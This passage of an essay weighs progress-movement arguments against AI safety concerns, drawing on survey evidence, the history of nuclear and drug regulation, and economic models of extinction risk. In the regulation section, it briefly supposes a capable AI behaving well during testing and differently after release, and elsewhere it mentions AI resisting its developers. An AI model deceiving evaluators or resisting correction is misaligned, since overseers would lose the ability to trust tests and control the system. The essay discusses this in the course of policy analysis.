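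Cowen's own writing from that month is mixed on this question. When the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday, he took the worriers' side in Marginal Revolution (2023). He said he took them far more seriously than most mainstream scientists did, and again urged them to publish peer-reviewed papers. This advice suggests he did not think that every warning held back all progress. But he also told them that mainstream scientists kept them around partly out of a "general negativism", and would use their alarm for other purposes. This is close to the fear that Mowshowitz attributed to him.

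A simpler explanation is that Cowen disagrees with the worriers about what AI can do. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that when intelligence becomes plentiful, the other things an economy needs become the bottleneck, and each extra bit of intelligence adds less. Someone who believes this can doubt the more dramatic forecasts without relying on a theory about voters.

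Hanson does not fit the theory of hidden motives. Mowshowitz named him as an open supporter of unrestricted progress who expects machines very different from us to replace biological humans. Hanson objected in the comments to the word "extinction", and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct because we differ from them. Mowshowitz softened the wording but still considered the outcome extinction. Hanson regards such machines as our descendants, so his public reasons for favouring unrestricted progress can be the same as his private ones.

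### Do attitudes to technology move together?

Crawford rejects the theory's main premise. "There is not a single dial of progress," he wrote in Collier and Crawford. A reader of Zvi likewise observed that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't think of them as progress.

People do not seem to have a single attitude to all technology. If they did, those who fear AI would usually fear nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food as well, but surveys find only a loose connection of this kind. The National Science Foundation's *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* compared Americans' opinions of science in general with their opinions of particular technologies. A one-point difference in whether people thought science would bring more opportunities to future generations went with a difference of only about 0.2 points in how dangerous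 they thought nuclear energy and GM food were. If this reflects cause and effect, a scare about AI that lowered Americans' confidence in science by a full point would make nuclear energy seem more dangerous by about 0.2 points.

The connection was slightly stronger for nanotechnology, perhaps because people rely on their general attitudes when a technology is new to them. The same may be true of AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which includes a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that general distrust of technology and dislike of risk both help shape opinions of AI. But people who saw more benefit in AI were more favourable to its use and no different in their views on its governance, whereas the single-dial theory implies that they should have been more hostile to rules.

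Other surveys also fit badly with one dial:

- In Britain, Ipsos' *The application of science* found that two-thirds of the public think technology enhances people's lives, but that AI divides opinion, as older controversies such as animal research do.
- An article in DC Journal on an American survey separated pessimism about AI from attitudes to social media and from a general unease with modern life, though it treated all three as parts of a broader orientation towards technology. Forty per cent of respondents saw AI as a threat to humanity, 33 per cent did not, and the rest were unsure.
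- Education and scientific knowledge strongly predict Americans' views on GM food and new nuclear plants, according to IEET's *Politics Don’t Always Play a Role in Attitudes Toward Science Issues*, but most people in every group agreed that childhood vaccines are safe. The Pew Research Center found no single background characteristic that explains opinion across such issues.

These surveys measure public opinion, and politics may work differently. *Nuclear Cognition (2022)* found that few Americans hold strong opinions on nuclear energy, and that support for it has risen and fallen mainly with worries about energy shortages. Political elites, by contrast, have held strong and ideologically consistent views, and the public has divided only where elites gave the cue. So if views on different kinds of progress do move together, the link is probably strongest among the politicians, campaigners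 and columnists who argue about technology for a living. They can also weaken that link. Scott Wiener has worked on both housing reform and AI safety bills, which should be nearly impossible if politicians could only favour speed on everything or caution on everything.

The best historical evidence for the theory is the antinuclear movement of the 1970s. Collier thinks that people had good reason to fear nuclear weapons and the fallout from tests, and that this fear spread to power stations. She says campaigners who publicise a real risk can't easily control how strongly people react, and she can imagine AI safety advocates making the same mistake. But the public already associated reactors with bombs. By analogy, alarm about superintelligence is more likely to lead to restrictions on medical or educational AI than on apartment buildings.

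### Steering technology

One alternative to speeding up or slowing down all technology together is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, thought bans wouldn't stop a dangerous technology. In his view, if people couldn't slow technology down, they should at least try to influence which technologies arrived first.

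Crawford accepts the principle but complains that he hears far more abstract advocacy for it than analysis of what to do in a specific field. Its advocates have to predict which technologies will do more good than harm, and which programmes will produce them. Without those predictions, he says, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". In 2024 he thought this was already happening with AI.

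Collier answered with the example of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has worked on security protocols for DNA synthesis machines, wastewater monitoring for viruses, and germicidal light. Very little of this is regulation. In AI, she pointed to better safety tests and to methods for getting useful work out of systems that might be dangerous. Her examples from biology are more convincing, because monitoring wastewater doesn't help anyone make a virus. A method for controlling an AI system also makes the system more useful, so companies may respond by building and selling more powerful ones.

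### A worked example: far-UVC

Far-UVC is an example of how one could answer Crawford. Hospitals have long used ultraviolet light to kill germs, but conventional lamps can burn skin and eyes, so people have to leave the room or the lamps have to point away from them. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually about 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb so strongly that most of the light stops in the outer layer of dead skin cells. Bacteria and viruses are much smaller than human cells and have no such layer, so the light can still damage them. In principle, a ceiling lamp could disinfect the air during a class.

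Effective altruists and progress writers both want the lamps, though effective altruists are thinking of engineered pandemics and progress writers of everyday colds and flu. Crawford hopes the lamps will "basically eliminate respiratory disease". He also supports measures that would help only in rare catastrophes, such as faster development of tests and vaccines, so his interests overlap with Collier's on more than the lamps.

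Crawford's questions about differential development are fairly easy to answer for lamps that kill airborne germs. It is hard to see how anyone could turn one into a weapon of mass destruction. The programme is also concrete. Researchers need to study the effects of long exposure on eyes and skin, measure the ozone the lamps produce, and find out whether people in schools and offices with lamps fall ill less often. Standards bodies can then set safe doses. Public money would help, because a school that buys lamps also protects its pupils' families, who pay nothing towards them.

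People can support any of this without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is. The lamps might slow the spread of a pathogen made with AI's help, and they will reduce colds even if no such pathogen appears. But they would be useless against an AI system that broke into a power grid or resisted its developers.

### Building the defences first

Crawford calls his general approach "solutionism". A solutionist admits that new technology creates dangers and treats them as problems to solve, without assuming that things will work out by themselves or that only a halt will help. In Collier and Crawford he calls this attitude "optimism of the will". He compares METR's tests of AI systems to Underwriters Laboratories' work on electrical goods. Solutionism sets him apart from people who treat talk of danger as an attack on progress, but it doesn't settle what to do if AI advances faster than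 anyone can make it safe.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more detailed proposal in November 2023. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, would put more effort into technologies that help people protect themselves, including defences against disease, more secure software and better ways to check information. He also wants power to stay dispersed, because he distrusts plans to make AI safe by handing it to a single company or government. He thought defence might not be enough, and in January 2025 he suggested that governments might also need a way to cut the world's large-scale computing power sharply for a year or two, to gain time.

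Whether a defence works can depend on the order in which technologies arrive. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect differs if a country deploys it before many states have long-range missiles. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Some might be so hard to defend against that society could avoid them only by not developing the underlying science. He finds a self-replicating machine of this kind plausible.

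Nielsen also doubts that people can sort technologies neatly into protective and dangerous ones. Devices that link brains to computers might help humans keep up with a rogue AI, but they would create new opportunities for abuse. An AI system that obeys its user perfectly would be a disaster in the hands of a doomsday cult. His argument suggests that defence alone can't deal with every danger, though it doesn't count against far-UVC.

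### Hammond's targeted caution

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the choice between "accelerate" and "decelerate" a false one. In a list of theses on AI published in 2024, he compared innovation to a search down branching paths, where the direction may matter more than the speed. He thinks the spread of AI is inevitable but superintelligence is not, because only two or three American companies are driving the race to build it. Other AI systems could still speed up science and cure diseases.

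Hammond wants closer oversight of the companies at the frontier together with deregulation across most of the economy. His reason for combining them is that legislators wrote today's laws assuming officials would miss many violations, so if AI makes monitoring cheap, every old rule becomes stricter in practice. If a city that now catches one in twenty breaches of its building code used software to catch nearly all of them, builders would face a much tougher code that nobody had voted for. On this argument, rapid progress in AI makes the abundance movement's reforms more urgent.

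He considers most proposed AI regulations ill-conceived or premature. As a temporary measure, he would require safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. He admits that the computing power used in training is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but it is simple to measure, and the threshold exempts small firms. If training becomes cheap enough for a company to build an equally dangerous model for $10 million, the government will have to choose between leaving that model unsupervised and extending the rule to many more developers.

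## Would AI regulation repeat the history of nuclear and drug regulation?

A rule like Hammond's would cover only a few companies at first, but many progress writers doubt it would stay that narrow. They think safety rules tighten easily and almost never loosen, so even a sensible rule can end up blocking useful things. This theory is called the regulatory ratchet, and its main examples are nuclear power and medicines.

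### How the ratchet works

Crawford (2023) illustrated the idea with the ethics boards that approve medical research in the United States. His essay, *Who regulates the regulators?*, draws on Scott Alexander's review of *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book by the doctor Simon Whitney. Research institutions set up the boards around 1974, after researchers had injected patients with cancer cells to see what would happen and had given hepatitis to mentally disabled children. For almost 25 years the boards were sometimes annoying but mostly did their job. Then institutions gave the real power to administrators who had never done research and whose job was to prevent lawsuits. One board wanted volunteers in a study of skin bacteria to read a warning about smallpox, which has been eradicated. Another wanted people in the middle of a heart attack to read and sign a four-page form. Whitney estimates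 that delaying one heart attack study by over a year led to 6,000 deaths.

The general mechanism goes roughly like this:

1. An accident or scandal persuades legislators to give a regulator the power to refuse permission.
2. If the regulator approves something harmful, the victims have names, and journalists ask who let it happen. If it blocks something useful, the people who would have benefited usually never find out.
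3. Officials therefore add a requirement after each scare. They get no credit for removing one, and plenty of blame if something then goes wrong.
4. Costs rise. Big companies hire specialists to handle the paperwork, while small ones leave or never enter. The survivors may come to like the rules, because, as the economic historian Marc Law notes, regulation can raise established firms' profits by keeping out competitors.
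5. The original danger may shrink, or someone may find a cheaper way to prevent it. But by then many people earn their living from the old rules, and nobody has much reason to repeal them.

Suppose a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year. Officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people, and that another year of tests would reveal it. The extra year would prevent 100 deaths on average, but 10,000 people would die without the medicine. Even so, an official who waits avoids almost all of the 2 per cent risk of causing a famous disaster.

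The theory doesn't fit every industry. American software companies have faced few new safety rules, even after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed private data across the web and the NotPetya attack of 2017 halted work at companies around the world. One likely reason is that no agency had to approve software before its release, so none could be blamed for allowing flawed products. If so, the ratchet is mainly a danger in systems that require prior permission, the kind Crawford most wants to avoid for AI.

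### What made American reactors expensive?

American nuclear power plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

One popular explanation comes from Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which Crawford (2021) summarised on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*. Regulators require plants to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Devanney argues that regulators treat a safety measure as reasonable so long as nuclear power still costs about as much as other electricity. If engineers made nuclear power 20 per cent cheaper than coal, regulators could require further precautions that used up the saving. On this account, nuclear power can never become cheaper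 than its rivals.

ALARA can't fully explain why reactors are so expensive to build in the United States. The Institute for Progress points out that every country has adopted it, including those that build reactors more cheaply, and that the US Navy follows it too.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs in more detail. Across 107 American plants, the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers normally expect costs to fall as builders learn from practice, but even among plants of the same standard design, the first was the cheapest in three cases out of four.

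They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, planning and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Some of the extra engineers and supervisors were needed because of new safety rules, and others because builders had started before the designs were ready, so the 72 per cent isn't an estimate of how much regulation cost.

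To better estimate the effect of regulation, the researchers studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety staff and inspections directly interfering with construction. Most of the rest came from design changes and falling productivity on site, and safety rules probably contributed to both. For example, Westinghouse redesigned the building so that natural air flow could help cool the reactor in an emergency, and the new steel shell was five times as thick.

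So 30 per cent is probably a minimum for that building. It is weak evidence about a whole plant, since the costs in this part of the study made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the total. The Institute for Progress nevertheless cites the study as finding that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the cost increase at plants between 1976 and 1988. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* describes safety regulation as only one of many factors.

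The Institute for Progress reports a much higher estimate from a 1980 study, which found that regulation introduced between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent. The two studies are compatible because they cover different years, and the older one includes the period when the number of rules was growing fastest.

### Strict rules and changing rules

Nuclear builders suffered badly from rules that changed during construction. The Institute for Progress reports that the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators applied many new requirements to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. At Diablo Canyon in California, components got in each other's way thousands of times, and each time workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved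 drawing. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites lost nearly six hours a week to redoing work. But they lost another 11 waiting for tools and materials, mostly because of bad management.

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, for much less money and 2.6 years faster on average. Its national power company saved even brilliant ideas for the next series of reactors and left the current one unchanged. The US Navy also reuses its designs. Its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 5,000 years without a major accident, and it cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion to under $2 billion in 2004 dollars. A nuclear ship still costs more than a conventional one. Strict safety standards are expensive, but judging by France and the Navy, stable designs and stable rules can prevent much of the waste.

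Regulators had some good reasons for changing the rules. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault, and they had badly underestimated the risk of tornadoes.

The extra scrutiny may also have made reactors safer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that before a 1971 court ruling forced the regulator to write its own environmental reports, reviews for construction permits took 14 months on average. Reviews already under way when the court ruled took an average of 40 months, and later ones took 33. He also found that reactors whose operating licence reviews took 10 per cent longer later had about 4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents each month. Benson warns that his data can't prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement, and fewer minor incidents doesn't necessarily mean fewer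 meltdowns.

He also describes a 1979 study by Linda Cohen that doesn't fit the usual picture of vetocracy. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that opponents raised at hearings. Reviews still took 11 months longer when opponents raised objections about accidents, but Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own doubts about reactor safety and that procedural tricks usually failed.

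### Did the commission end both accidents and construction?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. According to a slogan from the 2023 debate about pausing AI, the United States has had no major nuclear accident since then, because the commission didn't let anyone build a nuclear plant until 2023.

Both halves of that claim are wrong. In 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, a serious failure at a plant the commission was supervising. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) notes that the accident had no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public, so someone who counts only injuries might not call it major.

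Utilities also kept building plants after 1975 where they already had permits, and the commission issued operating licences for them through the 1980s. Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023) counted three more plants completed after 1993, and two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia followed in 2023 and 2024. But new orders stopped for about three decades after 1978.

The commission can't be the original cause of the decline, since Benson finds that licensing was already becoming slower and more demanding around 1970. By the 1980s, high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and enormous cost overruns, caused partly by regulation, had led companies to abandon many half-built reactors. Regulation had made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and probably somewhat safer, even before the accident at Three Mile Island.

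### The commission since 2024

Recent reforms test the claim that nuclear regulation only gets stricter. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate efficiently as well as safely. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a "wholesale revision" of the commission's regulations and set deadlines for its decisions.

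The commission has since rewritten many of its rules. In March 2026 it finalised a new licensing route that doesn't assume a particular type of reactor. C3 News Magazine, which supports the reforms, counted 69 further rules in progress. In September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors.

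A rule published on 3 November speeds up hearings on disputed applications. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule and simpler ones 12 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A second rule, published two weeks later, requires the commission's independent safety advisers to concentrate on new or noteworthy problems and ends their regular reviews of the commission's safety research. It takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

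These changes may be too hasty. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) says the number of overlapping legal changes is overwhelming the commission and could unsettle investors. It is unclear what the duty to be "efficient" means or what happens if the commission fails to meet it. Experienced staff are leaving, and one commissioner told Congress that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Even some reformers think the commission needs more people. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends ending mandatory hearings and reconsidering ALARA, but it also recommends providing enough staff in key offices.

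A reform in the 1990s went wrong. The commission combined the construction permit and the operating licence so that builders would know in advance that their design was acceptable, but at Vogtle, any departure from the approved design then needed several extra layers of approval. Current reforms show that a determined president and Congress can loosen old rules, though it took about fifty years. It's too early to know whether the reforms will make reactors cheaper or less safe.

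### Drugs after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the drug's American distributor for more evidence, and it never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The FDA already had to judge whether new drugs were safe, so the new requirement didn't address what had gone wrong. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market.

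In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new requirement by comparing the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the benefits they lost because useful drugs never appeared.

Peltzman first built a statistical model of how many new drugs reached the market each year before 1962. It matched those years well and predicted 41 a year afterwards, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16. He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they are charged. If a patient would pay $50 for a pill that costs $10, the surplus is $40, and the patient loses it if the pill never exists. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more than they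 saved, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on medicines.

Companies introduced about 44 new drugs a year from 1959 to 1962, but only 17 a year over the next four years. The FDA suggested that researchers had run out of easy discoveries, but critics replied that the number fell less sharply in other countries. The scandal may also have made companies more cautious, regardless of what Congress did.

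A harder problem is how to value proof that a drug works. Someone who takes a pill and recovers can't tell whether the pill was responsible, which is why Law thinks the market alone may not keep useless medicines out. Trials also produce knowledge that helps later patients and doctors. Peltzman used experts' judgements of drugs, but the knowledge gained from trials is hard to price.

The FDA was also slower than its counterparts abroad. The Cato Institute reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while British patients kept getting them. New managers at the responsible FDA division later cleared most of the backlog without a change in the law. Some of the delay therefore came from how officials applied the rules, and better management could reduce it.

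A later paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, examines two more recent policy changes. After the government made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The added competition also weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, but the paper estimates that patients gained more than they lost. It also finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine case is especially useful to critics of the FDA because officials moved faster than usual once the people dying from delay had become visible.

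The evidence on drugs supports the theory better than the evidence on reactors does. Peltzman could compare the years before and after a single change in the law, whereas reactor builders faced new rules, new designs and economic trouble at once.

### Aviation and Underwriters Laboratories

Collier says in Collier and Crawford that knowledgeable regulators can be good for an industry, and gives aviation as her example. A company can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies its design. Yet flying became cheap enough for ordinary people, and American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed dozens of passengers.

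Aviation regulators had some advantages. People won't buy tickets if they expect to crash, so airlines benefit from strict rules. A separate agency investigates accidents and can criticise the regulator. Airlines also make thousands of flights a day, which provides a steady supply of minor failures to learn from. AI companies have plenty of minor failures too, but those may not reveal how a much more capable system would behave.

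Aviation regulators still make both kinds of mistake. They let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 1973 they banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner couldn't fly there.

Crawford prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in the 1890s with money from insurers worried about fires from electric wiring. Its engineers tested products and certified the ones that met its standards. A manufacturer could often sell a product without the certificate, but insurers and shops increasingly asked for one, and more local building codes required it.

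This arrangement partly solves the problem of blame. An insurer pays when a building burns down but loses a customer when it demands pointless precautions, so it has a reason to avoid both too little safety and too much, unlike an official who gets blamed only for fires.

No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe caused by AI, so private testing bodies may work well for preventing everyday failures but still give companies too little reason to prevent the worst ones.

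The nuclear industry has something similar in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which power companies set up after Three Mile Island. It inspects every American plant and holds each to higher standards than the commission does. In *Nuclear's Dark Period*, Vernon gives it some of the credit for the industry's recovery. But its members were mostly local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they learned, whereas AI companies compete with one another and have more to keep secret.

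### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Supporters of regulation should worry that an AI regulator, like nuclear regulators, would have to revise its requirements often, because researchers are still discovering what AI systems can do and how to test them. It would also have to work very quickly. Eighteen months is fast for a reactor review, but an AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

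The costs would be different, though. A nuclear site may employ 5,000 construction workers, and the owner pays interest on billions of dollars during a delay. An AI company waiting for a test result can keep selling its existing model, and it doesn't have to tear out finished construction if the tests find a problem. The comparison with reactors is closer for small developers, who may not have the staff or money to comply with complicated rules.

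Safety advocates think the difference in possible harm between AI and these earlier technologies matters more. Engineers studied the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island and improved the others, and doctors stopped prescribing thalidomide. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone or permanently took power away from people, nobody could correct the mistake, so a government that waits for a disaster before it acts may act too late.

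The ratchet theory gives advocates another reason to worry. If officials mainly respond to past accidents, they will probably keep adding rules against familiar harms, such as fake images, and neglect a danger with no precedent. They could end up regulating ordinary AI products too much and potentially catastrophic systems too little.

Some participants in the 2023 pause debate were prepared to accept heavy regulation anyway. They argued that regulators usually prevent the harm they target, though they also prevent many good things, and that this might be a fair trade if the harm is human extinction. But a capable AI system might behave well during a test and differently after its release, or do serious damage while still in the laboratory. A regulator that approved such a system would hold back useful technology, as nuclear regulation did, without providing the safety. The case for strict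 licensing therefore depends on whether anyone can design tests that a dangerous system would fail.

### Would modest rules now prevent a panic later?

Many safety advocates argue that people who fear overregulation should support a few modest rules now, because frightened politicians tend to write bad laws in a hurry. If officials already understand the technology when an accident happens, they may be able to correct the specific fault rather than restrict everything.

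Three Mile Island is an example of what they want to avoid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing until February 1980, and the changes it then required added an estimated 10 per cent to the cost of labour for a new plant and 15 per cent to the cost of materials. Workers also installed steel and concrete much more slowly. In the case of thalidomide, alarm about an unsafe drug led Congress to require proof that drugs work.

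But both industries already had regulators, who didn't prevent the backlash. The Atomic Energy Commission had supervised private reactors since the 1950s, and was supposed to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. In 1972 it began hearings on emergency cooling systems, which lasted about 18 months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. Opponents accused it of hiding its own engineers' doubts. The commission then applied the new standards even to reactors that already had licences, and Congress soon abolished it. Early rules are more likely to prevent a backlash if the public trusts the people who enforce them. A regulator that seems too friendly to AI companies could make the eventual backlash worse.

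Critics also doubt that modest rules can stay modest, because loosening them is unpopular. Around 1990 the NRC proposed to stop regulating materials that exposed a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, compared with the roughly 620 that the average American receives. The public was furious, five states banned the waste from their landfills, and some people wanted the commissioners to face criminal charges. The commission gave up the plan. In the 2023 debate, opponents of an AI pause likewise listed temporary bans that had become permanent. One of their examples was the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which few people would want to lift.

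Collier's point that public alarm is hard to control also weakens the argument for acting early. Advocates may have to frighten voters to get even a modest law passed, and frightened voters may demand a much stricter one.

Legislators could reduce the risk by giving AI rules an expiry date, so that officials have to justify keeping them. They could also promise not to change the requirements for a model after its developer starts training it, much as the French kept their reactor designs fixed during construction. But a law might expire just before it was needed, and a company might discover, halfway through training, a danger that the requirements didn't cover.

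## How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

Critics of drug regulation count the patients who die while officials wait. Economists have made similar calculations for AI, weighing the growth and medicines people would miss if it were delayed against the chance that going ahead would kill everyone. They compare the two using utility, a measure of how good a year of life is to the person living it. They take the chance of extinction as given, though many progress writers doubt that anyone can estimate it.

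### A simple case

As an illustration, suppose AI would either make everyone ten times richer or, with probability d, kill everyone. Someone who wants the highest expected utility should accept AI if

(1 − d) × u(10c) > u(c)

Here c is yearly consumption today, u(c) is the utility of a year at that level, and death counts as zero.

The answer depends partly on how much people value being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

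The justifiable risk also depends on the curvature of utility, the γ in the earlier formula for interest rates. With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much.

If a year of life today has a utility of 6, a year with ten times the consumption has a utility of about 8.3 with a curvature of 1, 6.9 with a curvature of 2 and 6.5 with a curvature of 3. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore about 28, 13 and 8 per cent respectively. With a higher curvature, extra consumption loses value faster, so growth justifies less risk. With a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7. The average American already has six-sevenths of that, so even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 14 per cent.

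Poorer people have more to gain. On the same assumptions, with a curvature of 2, someone living on $10,000 a year should accept a risk of up to 55 per cent to become ten times richer. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones, but if AI caused extinction, it would also kill the people who would have refused the gamble.

### Jones's results

In Jones's first model, society can use AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10 per cent, and carries a chance δ of ending the world. Society should continue until

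u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer. If δ is 1 per cent, the right side is 10. With logarithmic utility, society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

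If δ is 2 per cent, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ. With logarithmic utility, the difference between them determines whether people should run AI for 40 years or shut it down at once, and nobody can currently measure the risk that precisely.

His second model has a single risk at the moment when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in the simple case and in Jones's model. (For the top row, Jones uses a curvature of 1.01.)

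| Curvature | Illustration: ten times richer | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: unlimited consumption | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At curvatures of 2 and 3, Jones's limits on the risk worth taking for growth are lower than those in the illustration. The illustration assumes that consumption never rises without AI, whereas in his model people would get rich anyway, but later. With a curvature of 2, this difference halves the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption, from 14 to 7 per cent.

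The last column shows the strongest argument for taking a large risk, which is longer life rather than higher consumption. If AI medicine halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones also describes cures and extinction as being "in the same units", because the benefit of curing cancer and the harm of extinction can both be measured in years of life.

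### Clancy's pause in science

Jones's limits also depend on how much people care about the distant future. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) made this central to his calculation of whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. He focused on the danger from engineered viruses. He left AI out because companies, not universities, lead its development, so his numbers don't apply to it directly.

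He begins with a parent who could delay the arrival of these viruses by a year. With no delay, the child faces an additional chance d of dying, and a child who dies will never have a child of their own. Two lifetimes are therefore at stake, and if each is worth U, the expected cost is 2dU. But the year of science also makes the grandchild's life better by a proportion x through higher income and y through better health. Science is worth it if

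2dU < (x + y)U

Clancy puts x at about 0.125 per cent and y at 0.26 per cent, so d has to be below roughly 0.2 per cent. A fuller model with more realistic assumptions about health lowers the limit to 0.13 per cent.

He based his estimates of d on a tournament in which superforecasters, people with good forecasting records, debated specialists. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of about 0.002 per cent a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply about 0.04 per cent. Both are far below the limit, so science easily passes the test as long as humanity survives.

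Extinction makes the result much less clear. Clancy subtracts a further cost from the benefits of science:

dₓ × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × E[V*]

Here dₓ is the yearly chance of extinction, p is the chance each year that the world keeps following its historical trends, and E[V*] is the expected value of the future once the world stops following them. He sets p at 98 per cent, mainly because AI might transform the world. With his numbers the fraction in the middle is almost exactly 1, so the loss is about dₓ times E[V*].

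In the fuller model, Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth roughly 8 to 11 days of life for everyone now alive. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.023 per cent. At that rate, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 95 years of humanity's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' risk estimate is about 140 times lower, and the threshold is about 19,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity specialists, but people who accept their estimate could oppose faster science out of concern for the next few generations, even if they give no weight to life in the distant future.

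### Cowen's "Stubborn Attachments"

Cowen defended economic growth on moral grounds in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, published by Stripe Press, an arm of Collison's company. He argues that societies should aim for the highest rate of growth they can sustain, while respecting basic human rights almost without exception. He counts leisure, unpaid work at home and a healthy environment as part of wealth. He thinks the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive today, a position he and the philosopher Derek Parfit had defended in 1992.

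His case for growth relies on compounding. After a century, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 2.7 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 1 per cent. But growth that ends in extinction isn't sustainable, so his principle values growth only on the condition that humanity survives.

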